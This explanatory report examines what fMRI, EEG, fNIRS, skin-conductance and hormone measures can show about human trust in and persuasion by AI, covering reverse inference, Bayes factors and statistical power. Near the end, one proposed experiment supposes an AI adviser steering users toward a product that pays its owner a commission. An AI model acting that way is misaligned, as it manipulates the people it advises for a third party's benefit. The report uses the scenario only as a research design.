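# What neuroimaging can and cannot show about AI persuasion and trust

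## What do these studies measure, and what do trust and persuasion mean?

Neuroimaging techniques record the activity of a living brain from outside the head. Researchers have used them, together with measures of sweat and hormones, to study how people respond to machines such as chatbots that argue a case, software that gives advice, and robots that share a job with a human worker. Some of these studies concern trust, roughly whether a person counts on the machine, and others concern persuasion, which is whether a message changes what the person thinks or does.

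Researchers use brain and body measurements partly because questionnaires have weaknesses. Hopko and Mehta (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, point out that a survey interrupts the task, can prompt participants to think about trust, and tempts pilots or factory workers to give the answer their employer would like. They hoped for a continuous signal that would let an automated system respond to changes in its operator's trust. But scanners and sensors measure blood oxygen, voltage, sweat or hormone concentrations, and researchers must infer a state of mind such as trust from these.

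### What the instruments record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen. The participant lies inside a strong magnet, and the scanner picks up a signal that weakens where the blood holds more haemoglobin without oxygen. When neurons in one patch of brain work harder, nearby vessels widen and deliver more oxygen than the neurons use. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise in blood flow at 30–50% and the rise in oxygen use at only 10–15%. The blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal therefore rises, typically by less than 1%, and peaks four to six seconds after the neurons were active. fMRI covers the whole brain in small cubes called voxels, usually a few millimetres across, and locates activity better than any other instrument described here. Its timing is so poor that a person can finish reading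 a chatbot's sentence before the signal from the first word has peaked.

Researchers dispute how closely the fMRI signal tracks neural activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic and other tasks and separately estimated their oxygen use. In about 40% of the voxels where the fMRI signal changed, oxygen use appeared to change in the opposite direction. Noise may account for much of that figure, because in most of those voxels the oxygen estimates varied so widely between participants that the direction of change is uncertain. Where the direction is clear, increases in the signal nearly always came with increases in oxygen use. Decreases in the signal are much harder to interpret, so a report that a brain area "shut down" when people dealt with a machine deserves more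 suspicion than a report that it became more active.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures neural activity more directly. Electrodes on the scalp record, millisecond by millisecond, the small voltages that arise when tens of thousands of neurons are active together. But the skull and scalp smear the currents, so each electrode picks up a mixture of sources. Burle, Spieser and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG*, put the resulting spatial resolution at roughly 5 to 9 centimetres and argue that the smearing also distorts timing. When they simulated two patches of cortex whose activity peaked 150 milliseconds apart, the peaks at the electrodes above them were only 73 milliseconds apart.

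The brain's response to a single event is tiny compared with its background voltage, so researchers repeat the event many times and average the recordings that follow each repetition. The result is an event-related potential, a wave with named peaks such as the N1, the first negative peak, and the P300, a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after the event. (Different laboratories sometimes use different names for the same peak, according to the review *Electrophysiological Correlates of Romantic Love*.) Averaging requires events with a clear start, such as the moment when a screen reveals that an adviser was wrong. A five-minute conversation with a chatbot contains few such moments. Accordingly, most of the experiments that Hopko and Mehta reviewed, the majority of them EEG studies, showed people correct and incorrect answers from an algorithm.

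Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to measure the same blood response as fMRI. A cap holds light sources and detectors about three centimetres apart. Near-infrared light passes through skin and bone, and haemoglobin absorbs it differently depending on whether it carries oxygen. *The present and future use of functional near‐infrared spectroscopy* (Pinti, Tachtsidis and colleagues, 2018) gives a depth of 1.5 to 2 centimetres and a spatial precision of 2 to 3 centimetres. The device can take ten samples a second, but the blood response takes about six seconds to peak, so the extra samples only trace a slow curve more smoothly. People can sit up, talk and walk while wearing the cap, but it measures only the outer cortex. It cannot measure the amygdala, which an fMRI study in Hopko and Mehta's review linked to trust in aircraft-conflict alerts. Researchers also disagree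 on how to analyse the recordings. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* (Yücel, Luke and colleagues, 2025), 38 teams analysed the same data. Nearly 80% of the teams agreed about results for the group, and fewer agreed about individuals.

Electrodes on the hand measure skin conductance, which is how easily a weak current passes through the skin. It depends on sweat, and the palm's sweat glands are controlled by the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body to act or flee. Skin conductance doesn't show where in the brain anything happened. A response typically comes one to five seconds after its trigger, but many things can trigger one. According to *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, practically any task raises skin conductance, as do deep breaths, and people at rest produce one to three spontaneous responses a minute. Studies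 cited in *Perceiving blocks of emotional pictures and sounds* found that the signal grows with arousal whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant, so delight at a robot and alarm at it would look much the same.

Hormone assays are laboratory tests that measure how much of a hormone is in a sample of blood, saliva or urine. Trust researchers have mostly been interested in oxytocin, which the brain releases both into the bloodstream and within itself. They usually want to know about oxytocin in the brain, but the samples come from the rest of the body. *Advances in human oxytocin measurement* (Tabak, Leng and colleagues, 2022) cites a meta-analysis that found no correlation at baseline between oxytocin in blood and in the fluid around the brain. Different assay techniques also often disagree with one another, and a short pulse of the hormone can come and go between samples. Even a perfect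 measurement would be ambiguous, because studies have associated higher oxytocin both with bonding and with stress among strangers.

### What a contrast shows

An fMRI signal has no natural zero that marks an inactive brain area, so researchers measure it under two conditions and report the difference, called a contrast. In the simplest case, a participant alternates between tapping their fingers for 30 seconds and resting for 30 seconds. A statistical model then identifies the voxels where the signal rose and fell in step with the tapping, which will include those in the areas that control the hand.

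Subtraction removes whatever the two conditions share and keeps everything that differs. Tapping differs from rest in movement, but also in the feeling at the fingertips, the effort of keeping time and the attention required. A stricter control condition removes some of these other differences, so the choice of control affects the result. In the experiment by Epp and colleagues, the same arithmetic produced larger changes compared with rest than compared with a simple control task.

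Suppose people in a scanner weigh advice from an AI in half the blocks and from a human expert in the other half, and a patch of prefrontal cortex gives a stronger signal for the AI. The contrast shows only that this patch responded more in the AI condition, not that it is a centre for trust or distrust. The cause might be surprise, or the extra work of judging an unfamiliar kind of adviser. An area that contributed equally to trust in both conditions would not appear on the map, because its signal would cancel out.

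The map also doesn't show what else makes the patch respond. Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, stress that standard analyses give no evidence that an activation is specific to the process under study. They trained a decoder, a statistical model that predicts the mental process from the brain map, on tens of thousands of maps from other laboratories. It learned to identify face recognition largely by activity related to the right hand, because participants in those experiments usually answered with a right-hand button. It also confused perceiving emotion with perceiving faces, because experimenters mostly test emotion perception by showing faces. Inferring a mental process from an active area is called reverse inference, and it has its own literature.

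### Trust, reliance and calibration

A second difficulty, which better instruments would not remove, is that "trust" covers several things. As an attitude, trust is a belief that another party will perform well or act fairly. The definition that Hopko and Mehta found cited most often comes from Lee and See, who called trust "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The dermatology experiment *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* uses this wording. As behaviour, trust means accepting a risk that depends on the other party, such as handing over money that they may not return. Reliance means following a machine's advice or using its output.

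Both the dermatology experiment and *Why we believe chatbots* treat reliance as the outward expression of trust, which it often is. But people also follow advice they doubt when they are in a hurry, or check advice they believe out of caution, so it is safer to define reliance by behavior alone. Calibration is a separate concept that describes how closely trust rises and falls with the other party's actual reliability.

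A man might ask a chatbot to help with his tax return after saying he doesn't believe such programs understand tax law. His trust, as an attitude, is low. But the return is due that night, so he copies the chatbot's figures into the form anyway, which is heavy reliance. One figure is a large deduction that an accountant could have checked. By claiming it unchecked, he accepts the risk of a penalty, which is trust as behaviour. If the chatbot handles wages correctly but gets foreign income wrong, calibrated trust would mean believing it about wages and doubting it about foreign income. He doubts it equally on both, so his trust is badly calibrated, but a questionnaire would show only that it is low.

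Calibration is also the hardest of these to measure. The experimenter has to know when the machine is right and vary its accuracy, because a study in which the machine is equally accurate throughout cannot show whether trust follows accuracy. Asking people whether they can tell when to trust the machine measures only how confident they are that they can. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* treats this confidence separately and calls it perceived calibration.

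What trust means also depends on the kind of machine. Hopko and Mehta write that trust in another person rests on that person's integrity, ability and benevolence, whereas trust in automation rests mainly on how capable the system seems. Trust in a luggage scanner fits the second description, but trust in a chatbot that apologises and offers sympathy may draw on both, so a finding about one may not apply to the other. The questionnaires that researchers compare brain signals against also differ. In work that Hopko and Mehta cite, two validated trust scales, one for automation in general and one for robots, measured different perceptions and were not interchangeable.

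### Persuasion and the label design

Persuasion is a change in attitude, belief or behaviour that a message or conversation causes. Someone who agrees with a chatbot at the end of a conversation may have agreed at the start, or may have changed their mind because of something in the news. To show persuasion, an experimenter therefore needs a comparison, ideally between people randomly assigned to receive the message and people randomly assigned not to. Asking people how convincing they find a message is not enough, because they often give high ratings to arguments for what they already believe. Persuasion can also happen without trust, as when a reader distrusts the source but the argument still changes their mind.

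Much research on AI compares human and machine sources with a label design. All participants receive content of the same origin, but some are told it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. A study in Hopko and Mehta's review used a similar design. Participants searched X-ray images of luggage for a knife, with advice from either a human or a computer, and both advisers were right 60% of the time. Because the advisers were equally accurate, any difference in how people responded is more likely to reflect their beliefs about the adviser than the quality of the advice.

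Holding the content fixed also limits the design, because it removes everything an AI might do differently from a person, including which arguments it picks, how many facts it uses and how it adapts to an objection. If the AI label makes a paragraph less convincing, people discount what they think a machine wrote. AI could still be a strong persuader, because real, unlabeled AI messages might persuade better than human ones. Only comparing actual AI output with human output, or with no message, can settle that. The label also works only if participants believe it, and its meaning changes over time, since "a computer" meant something different to people before fluent chatbots existed.

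### Four claims of rising strength

Imagine that forty people in a scanner read health advice, some of it with an AI label and some with a doctor's name. The researchers might go on to make any of four claims:

1. The brain or body responds differently. A sound contrast between the two labels supports this, provided that the difference would hold up beyond those forty people.
2. A named mental process occurred, such as distrust. This needs evidence that the signal appears with distrust and seldom without it, which the contrast alone does not supply.
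3. The person's trust or opinion changed. Here the researchers must measure the trust or the opinion itself, by questionnaire or by behaviour, and compare it with what it was before the advice or would have been without it.
4. AI caused a change that lasts. This takes real AI output, random assignment to a comparison group, and a second measurement days or weeks later.

A study does not have to establish these claims in order. An online experiment with thousands of participants, a control group and a follow-up survey can support the last claim without recording any brain signals, while a well-executed scan may support only the first. The following sections cover which of these claims each study supports.

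## What can be concluded from a brain area becoming active?

If a brain area responds more strongly to advice from an AI than to the same advice from a doctor, concluding that the AI made people wary, or that they enjoyed it, would be a reverse inference, which means reasoning from brain activity back to a mental process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of such reasoning in fMRI articles, admitted to it in his own work, and calculated how much evidence it provides. Poldrack (2008) later observed that it was especially common in neuroeconomics and social neuroscience, where researchers often don't know which basic processes a task involves. Research on trust in machines borrows from both fields.

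### The form of the argument

Poldrack breaks a reverse inference into three steps:

1. In this experiment, brain area Z was active during task A.
2. In earlier experiments, area Z was active when researchers believed that mental process X was at work.
3. Therefore task A involves process X.

In one of his examples, players in an economic game could punish partners who had cheated them. The dorsal striatum, a deep brain structure that earlier studies had linked to reward, was active during effective punishment, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another, the striatum of mother rats was more active when they suckled their pups than when they were given cocaine, and the researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

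The conclusion does not follow from the steps before it, a mistake logicians call affirming the consequent. "If X, then Z" and "Z" do not together imply "X". Rain comes with clouds, for example, but clouds don't prove that it is raining. The argument would be valid if area Z were active only during process X, but brain areas are rarely that specialised. In 2011 *The New York Times* published an article by Martin Lindstrom, a marketing consultant, who took activity in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, as a sign that people love their iPhones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied in a letter that insula activity could reflect several psychological processes and that, in studies of decision making, it is more often associated with negative emotions than with positive ones.

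Researchers have interpreted activity in the same brain area in many different ways. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* (Cao and Reimann, 2020) reviewed more than 50 fMRI studies of consumers and tabulated how researchers had interpreted each area. They had linked the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead, to reward, empathy, judgments about people, inferring what others are thinking and evaluating one's own preferences. They had linked the insula to expected losses, reward, empathic concern and, in a study of beloved brands, addiction and love. A researcher who found either area active while people talked to a chatbot could therefore cite earlier studies in support of several incompatible conclusions.

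The second step also has a weakness, because earlier experimenters may have been wrong about which process their task involved. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, counted more than 1,800 papers whose title or abstract contains the phrase "working memory task". Using that name assumes that the task isolates working memory, which researchers have to show. Calling an economic game a "trust game" likewise assumes that the game isolates trust.

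### How much evidence an active area provides

An invalid argument can still supply evidence. Clouds don't prove rain, but they make it more likely, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) × P(X) / [P(Z | X) × P(X) + P(Z | not X) × P(not X)]

P(X), the prior, is the probability that process X occurs in this task, judged before anyone looks at the scan. P(Z | X) is the probability that area Z is active when X occurs, and P(Z | not X) is the probability that Z is active when X does not occur. The result, P(X | Z), is the posterior, the probability that X occurs given that Z is active.

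The arithmetic is easier with odds. A probability of 0.2 corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, and the theorem then reduces to a multiplication:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(Z | X) / P(Z | not X)

The ratio at the end is the Bayes factor. It measures the area's selectivity, which is how much more often the area is active when the process occurs than when it does not. In Poldrack's weather example, it rains on 20% of days, 30% of days are cloudy, and every rainy day is cloudy. One dry day in eight is therefore also cloudy, which gives a Bayes factor of 8. Clouds raise the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.67, so one cloudy day in three is still dry.

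Poldrack used the BrainMap database to find such a ratio for Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe. The database then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers. He was testing the common inference that activity in this area implies language processing. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in the area and counted the comparisons with activity inside it.

| Type of comparison | Activity in the cube | No activity reported | Total | Share with activity |
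|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 166 | 703 | 869 | 19.1% |
| Not language | 199 | 2,154 | 2,353 | 8.5% |

Dividing 19.1% by 8.5% gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3. If the probability of language processing was 0.5 beforehand, activity in the cube raises it to 0.69. This is weak evidence by a convention among statisticians that Poldrack cites, in which a factor between 1 and 3 is weak, between 3 and 10 is moderate, and above 10 is strong.

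A prior of 0.5 is generous, because researchers usually resort to reverse inference when their task did not directly manipulate the process. From a prior of 0.2, the same activity raises the probability of language processing only to about 0.36. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.9 (from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 9 to 1) would take a Bayes factor of 36, about sixteen times what the cube provides. If other evidence had already put the probability at 0.9, the activity would raise it to 0.95. A reverse inference from an area like this one therefore supports a confident conclusion only if there was good reason to be confident before the scan.

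The absence of activity is even less informative. About 81% of the language comparisons reported no activity in the cube, against 92% of the others, so a report of no activity lowers the probability that a comparison involved language only from 0.50 to 0.47. Similarly, finding no response in some "trust area" is weak evidence that trust was absent.

Selectivity also depends on the size of the area the researcher considers. Poldrack repeated the count with cubes of different widths around the same point. The last two columns here show the posterior probabilities his Bayes factors give for priors of 0.2 and 0.5.

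| Width of cube | Bayes factor | Prior of 0.2 becomes | Prior of 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The part of the frontal lobe that researchers often equate with Broca's area has roughly the volume of a 28 mm cube, which suggests a Bayes factor of around 2 for many everyday reverse inferences. Region size also matters for the choice of instrument, because fNIRS and EEG locate activity only to within a few centimetres. If other areas behave like this one, those instruments cannot use the smaller, more selective regions.

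These counts describe what researchers published, so they over-represent popular topics, and "no activity reported" may only mean that a real response fell short of a statistical threshold. They also describe groups, and Chandler (2025) points out in *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* that a correlation found across a group need not hold for a given member. This matters if an employer or a court wants to know what a particular person felt.

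### Attributing a mind, and finding something rewarding

Two reverse inferences are especially natural in research on AI. One is to conclude from activity in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ) that people attributed a mind to the machine. The TPJ lies above and behind the ear, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and belongs to the mentalizing network, a set of areas often active when people think about other minds. The other is to conclude from activity in the striatum that people found the machine rewarding.

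The TPJ responds to thoughts about minds, but also to other things. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, used high-resolution fMRI to separate a part that responds to stories about people's thoughts from a neighbouring part that responds when something unexpected draws a person's attention. An earlier study at lower resolution had found evidence consistent with a single region doing both. Igelström, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Topographical Organization of Attentional, Social, and Memory Processes*, scanned people during five tasks involving social judgment, attention or memory. One upper part of the right TPJ was active in all five, while other parts were specific to attributing beliefs, redirecting attention or spotting a rare item. How to interpret the activity therefore depends heavily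 on its precise position, which a report that names only the TPJ leaves out.

Neither experiment yields a Bayes factor for a new study. Igelström and colleagues chose their five tasks because they were known to activate the TPJ, so the results cannot show how often the region is active in general. Suppose, for illustration, that the TPJ is more active in 60% of comparisons where one condition makes people think more about a mind, and in 20% of comparisons where it does not. The Bayes factor is then 3, which raises a prior of 0.2 to 0.43. If the AI's replies were also more surprising than the human's, so that attention alone would activate the region half the time, the factor would fall to 1.2 and the prior would rise only to 0.23. If the researchers had instead matched the replies so closely that other causes would activate the region only 5% of the time, the factor would be 12 and the posterior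 0.75, though the brain map could look the same in all three cases.

Conditions should be matched for time spent on each reply as well as for surprise. Poldrack and Yarkoni note that the fMRI signal roughly adds up over time, so an area that is active for longer gives a larger signal, whatever the reason. If people spend longer on a reply because they believe a machine wrote it, many areas may respond more strongly.

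Even if the TPJ responded only when people think about mental states, its activity would show at most that they had considered them. Researchers would still have to ask people what they concluded. Scholz and colleagues scanned people reading stories, and a reader can follow what a character thinks without believing that the character exists. Similarly, someone who wonders whether a chatbot understands a question, and decides that it doesn't, has still thought about mental states.

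Activity in the striatum is similarly hard to interpret, because "reward" has a broad meaning in the literature. Neurosynth's *Topic 7*, an automated summary from a database of published scans, draws on 1,218 studies. Its leading words include "reward", "striatum" and "motivation", but also "learning", "loss", "punishment", "aversive" and "error". These words describe experiments in which people win, lose, anticipate an outcome or discover that they guessed wrong. In a typical study of machine advice, participants learn after each decision whether the advice was correct, so striatal activity may reflect learning from that feedback rather than any liking for the machine. In one persuasion study that Cao and Reimann list, activity in the caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, was interpreted in terms of trust, reward and learning together.

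### Is reverse inference a fallacy?

Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, objected to the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which had begun to appear in peer reviews, and recalled that his original article had recommended reverse inference as a source of new ideas. Philosophers call this abduction, or reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, separate a weak version of reverse inference, which picks out a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong version, which justifies accepting it. TPJ activity during a conversation with a chatbot is a decent reason to run another experiment that measures what people believe about the chatbot's mind, but a poor basis for concluding that they believe it has one.

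A stronger defence of reverse inference, made by Hutzler (2014) in *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, is that researchers should judge selectivity within a given task. The cube in Broca's area showed weak selectivity partly because Poldrack counted its activity in every kind of experiment. If someone is known to be reading, researchers can leave out experiments on most of the other things that might activate the area. In the invented example above, matching the replies for surprise had the same effect, raising the factor from 3 to 12. Poldrack accepted the analysis but replied that researchers mostly use reverse inference in unfamiliar tasks, where they don't know what to expect. Conversation with a fluent chatbot is such a task, and researchers have few earlier scans to show what other mental processes it involves. Hutzler's approach could become useful as those scans accumulate,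 provided that laboratories use similar tasks.

The philosopher Edouard Machery, whom Poldrack and Yarkoni cite alongside Hutzler, proposes using brain activity to compare two specific hypotheses instead of comparing one process with all others. Researchers would calculate how much more probable the activity is under one hypothesis than under the other. This is still a ratio of two probabilities, but calculating it doesn't require a prior or a survey of everything the brain does.

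The result depends on which rival hypothesis is used for comparison. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the striatum is active in 50% of comparisons where people enjoy something, in 45% where they learn from feedback, and in 10% where they merely read. Striatal activity then favours enjoyment over reading by a factor of 5, but over learning by a factor of only 1.1. A paper that compares enjoyment only with reading will look convincing because it leaves out learning. The method also does not show that either hypothesis is probable, since the better of two explanations can still be unlikely.

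### Forward inference

There is a way to use brain scans without putting a name to any area's activity. In a companion to Poldrack's article, Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, started from two theories that disagree about whether two conditions involve the same mental processes. If one theory holds that the conditions differ only in degree, and the other that one of them involves an extra process, then qualitatively different patterns of brain activity favour the second theory. Researchers don't need to know what each area does, so low selectivity is no obstacle. (Other writers, including the philosophers Calzavarini and Cevolani, use "forward inference" for the ordinary step from a known process to the activity it produces.)

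Henson's example concerns recognition memory. Some psychologists think that a remembered word differs from a familiar one only in the strength of a single memory signal, while others think that recollection and familiarity are two processes. He and his colleagues scanned 11 volunteers who saw words and reported whether they remembered encountering each one earlier or just knew they had. An area at the back of the brain, the posterior cingulate, responded more to remembered words, and an area in the right frontal lobe responded more to known ones. A single signal that was stronger for remembered words would not easily produce both results.

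Two maps showing activity in different places are not enough for this argument, because an area may have narrowly missed the statistical threshold in one condition. Henson requires at least a statistical interaction, meaning evidence that the difference between conditions varies between areas. He also wants both areas to change in the same direction from a third, baseline condition, because otherwise a single process might be raising activity in one area and suppressing it in the other. At the time, few studies had reported tests that met these criteria.

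Forward inference assumes that, within one experiment, the same process does not use different areas in different conditions. Its conclusions also depend on which theories are being compared. In a follow-up, Henson and colleagues asked people how confident they were about each word, and the right frontal area responded most when they were unsure, whether the word was old or new. A theory with one memory signal and an extra checking step for doubtful cases could explain that. Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, adds that patterns may differ only because people answer "yes" more often in one condition, and that many psychological theories make no predictions about the brain. The method worked better in four studies that asked people to judge arguments either for logical validity or for plausibility. All four found somewhat different patterns for the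 two questions, and three of them used identical arguments for both. Heit takes these results as support for theories with two kinds of reasoning over theories with one.

Research on trust in AI could use this design. Suppose one theory holds that people treat any failure by an AI as a lack of competence, and another holds that they also judge its motives. Experimenters could have an AI adviser fail in two ways, by making an honest mistake or by steering the user towards a product that pays its owner a commission. They would match the two failures for the size of the loss and the degree of surprise. The first theory predicts that brain responses to the two failures differ at most in degree, and the second predicts a difference in kind. A difference in kind would support the second theory even if researchers could not tell whether insula activity reflects disgust or betrayal. They would still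 need to measure separately whether participants trusted the AI less.

### Estimating selectivity from thousands of scans

Poldrack's count relied on a database compiled by hand. Tal Yarkoni and colleagues automated the work with Neurosynth, which they introduced in *Large-scale automated synthesis of human functional neuroimaging data* (2011). The software extracts the coordinates of active spots and the words from published articles. It can then estimate how often a location is active in studies that use the word "pain", and how likely a study is to use the word "pain" if that location is active. By the time of Poldrack and Yarkoni's review, Neurosynth covered more than 10,000 studies and 360,000 activations.

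Combining many studies gives a clearer picture of the front part of the insula. Single studies had linked it to pain, sustained attention, the sounds of words, monitoring errors and much else. Chang and colleagues searched Neurosynth and found that nearly every kind of task activated the area, but that it was most strongly associated with switching between tasks and holding back a response. Poldrack and Yarkoni suggest that it contributes something basic to all goal-directed thinking. If so, activity there is weak evidence that someone loves their phone.

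Neurosynth's output still needs careful interpretation. *Pay What You Want!*, a small fMRI study of voluntary payments for music, looked up one spot in the lingual gyrus, at the back of the brain. Neurosynth returned posterior probabilities of 0.68 for visual processing, 0.82 for visual attention and 0.84 for emotional information. These add up to more than 1 because a study can involve all three. The 0.84 doesn't mean that emotion was 84% likely in the music experiment, since a posterior depends on its prior. *Systems-level decoding reveals the cognitive and behavioral profile* explains that the Neurosynth decoder sets every prior at 0.5, however rare the process is. If the lingual gyrus figures use that setting, 0.84 corresponds to a Bayes factor of about 5, and a more sceptical prior of 0.2 would lower the posterior to 0.57. Visual processing had the highest z-score, 4.57, but the lowest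 posterior. A z-score reflects how sure researchers can be that an association exists, and with thousands of studies they can be very sure of a weak one.

Experts still disagree about how to read these results. Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate, an area in the middle of the frontal lobes, is selective for pain. Yarkoni, who built Neurosynth, replied in *Still not selective* that the database does not support this.

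A later method replaces the fixed prior with one that researchers can set to match their own experiment. Rubin, Koyejo and colleagues (2017), in *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition*, trained a statistical model on 11,406 studies to find 200 topics, each of which pairs a small brain region with a set of words. One topic pairs the TPJ with mentalizing and another pairs the ventral striatum with reward. When researchers supply the context of their experiment, the same activity in the left frontal lobe gets one interpretation in a study of language and another in a study of emotional control. The tool thus automates Hutzler's idea of taking the task into account. Only about half of the topics had a clear interpretation.

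Other decoders use whole patterns of activity in individual participants rather than published coordinates. Poldrack and colleagues trained one that identified, with more than 80% accuracy, which of eight tasks a person was doing, using scans of people it had not been trained on. A later version that chose among 26 comparisons was still right more than half the time. Poldrack and Yarkoni caution that these scores depend heavily on the short list of options. A decoder with only two options, trust and distrust, will assign one of them even to a participant who is bored. Decoders trained on trust itself raise further questions, which this report discusses alongside the studies of machine advice.

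### The vocabulary of the databases

More scans give a better count of how often a brain area is active during each kind of mental process, but researchers still have to decide which kinds to count. In 2005, the BrainMap database divided cognition into attention, language, memory, music, reasoning, bodily sensation, space and time, with finer divisions only for language and memory. According to *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response*, it now has five main domains and more than 50 subdomains. These categories are still coarse for distinguishing wariness of a machine from surprise at it.

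Neurosynth has many more entries, because the software takes them from abstracts automatically. *Systems-level decoding* puts the number at about 3,000 and notes that some are names of brain areas and others are stray expressions such as "greater extent" and "relied". A word in an abstract need not describe what the participants did, so the entry for "relied" may not be useful for studying reliance on AI. The software also cannot reliably distinguish reported increases in the signal from decreases.

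*NeuroQuery, comprehensive meta-analysis of human brain mapping* points out that automated summaries of this kind can handle only concepts that are easy to define. Trust is hard to define, so a database with a "trust" label would probably mix studies of an attitude, of handing over money and of following advice, and a Bayes factor for the mixture would apply to none of them. The decoder that Menuet and colleagues built had a related problem because it learned to recognise face perception by the button presses that went with it. Poldrack and Yarkoni think the solution is a formal catalogue of mental processes and the relations between them, and describe one attempt, the Cognitive Atlas. More scans cannot replace such a catalogue, because software cannot count a process that researchers have not yet defined.

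### Behaviour faces the same problem

Poldrack's article points out that any observable measure, whether of the brain or of behaviour, supports an inference about the mind only as far as it is selective for one mental process. Chandler gives the example that people smile when they are amused and also when they are uncomfortable. The same limit applies to fNIRS caps and skin sensors, and *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* warns about it for fNIRS.

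Reaction times illustrate this. Psychologists often take a quick choice as a sign of intuition and a slow one as a sign of deliberation. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) showed that people also choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option. Once strength of preference was taken into account in two data sets, neither type of choice was systematically faster, and changing the options on offer could predictably reproduce the usual difference or remove it. Someone who quickly accepts a chatbot's suggestion may be trusting it without thinking, or may have found the suggestion obviously good.

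This bears on Poldrack's own proposal to raise the prior with behavioural evidence. He cited work by Joshua Greene and colleagues, who inferred from brain activity that certain moral dilemmas engage emotion, and supported the inference with reaction times. But inferring emotional conflict from a slow answer is also a reverse inference. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique from December 2025, argues that the brain evidence for Greene's theory fails because the areas concerned take part in many processes. Two ambiguous measures support each other if their alternative explanations differ, but the second adds little if a single confound, such as difficulty, could produce both results.

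Following advice is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose people in an experiment accept a machine's recommendation 80% of the time when they trust it, and still accept it 60% of the time when they don't, because checking takes effort. With these invented figures, the Bayes factor for trust is only 1.3, which is weaker than the one for activity in Broca's area. Behaviour does have an advantage when it is what the researchers want to know about. If the question is whether doctors follow an AI's diagnosis, a record of their decisions answers it without any inference about their mental states. Researchers studying AI are hardly ever interested in striatal activity for its own sake, so they nearly always have to infer a mental state from a scan.

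## Can results from a few dozen people be relied on?

Even if a brain response has only one plausible interpretation, it may be an accident of who volunteered for the study. According to *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022), scanning costs about $1,000 an hour and the median neuroimaging study has about 25 participants. A few dozen people can be plenty for detecting a strong response that nearly everyone shares, but far too few for explaining why one person trusts a machine more than another does.

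### What 22 people can show

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real effect. Detecting an effect usually means passing a significance test, which a study would pass only 5% of the time if there were no effect.

Suppose 22 people in a scanner each read some advice with an AI label and some with a doctor's name. For each person, the researchers subtract one brain area's response to the doctor's advice from its response to the AI's. Suppose the effect size is 0.5, meaning that the average difference in the whole population is half the standard deviation, which measures how much the differences vary between people.

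The average among 22 volunteers will seldom be exactly 0.5, because it varies from one group to the next, with a standard error of 1/√22, or about 0.21. To pass the test, the average must be at least 2.08 standard errors from zero, which is 0.44. Because 0.5 is only slightly above 0.44, about 60% of such studies would detect the effect.

The researchers might instead compare people with one another, asking whether those with a stronger response to the AI label also report less trust in AI. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 22 people has only a 27% chance of detecting it, because a correlation in a group that small must reach 0.42 to be significant.

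| True effect | Chance of detection with 22 people | Smallest significant estimate | People needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-person difference of 0.8 | 95% | 0.44 | 15 |
| Within-person difference of 0.5 | 60% | 0.44 | 34 |
| Within-person difference of 0.2 | 15% | 0.44 | 199 |
| Correlation between people of 0.3 | 27% | 0.42 | 85 |
| Correlation between people of 0.1 | 7% | 0.42 | 780 |

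*From maps to models* (Sadil and Lindquist, 2026) gives the sample sizes for within-person differences. All of these figures assume a single test on one brain area. A map of 100,000 voxels with no real effect would contain about 5,000 false alarms at the 5% threshold, so researchers use a stricter threshold to correct for multiple tests. At a 0.1% threshold, the 22-person study would have only about a 10% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 in a given voxel.

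### Why significant results from weak studies overstate effects

A significant estimate from a small study is probably too large, because only large estimates can reach significance. In 22-person studies, if the true difference is 0.5, the significant estimates average about 0.65. If the true difference is 0.2, every significant estimate in the right direction is more than twice the true value. For a true correlation of 0.3, the significant estimates average a little over 0.5. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It does most harm when journals publish mainly significant results, because other researchers then plan their studies around the inflated estimates and recruit too few people.

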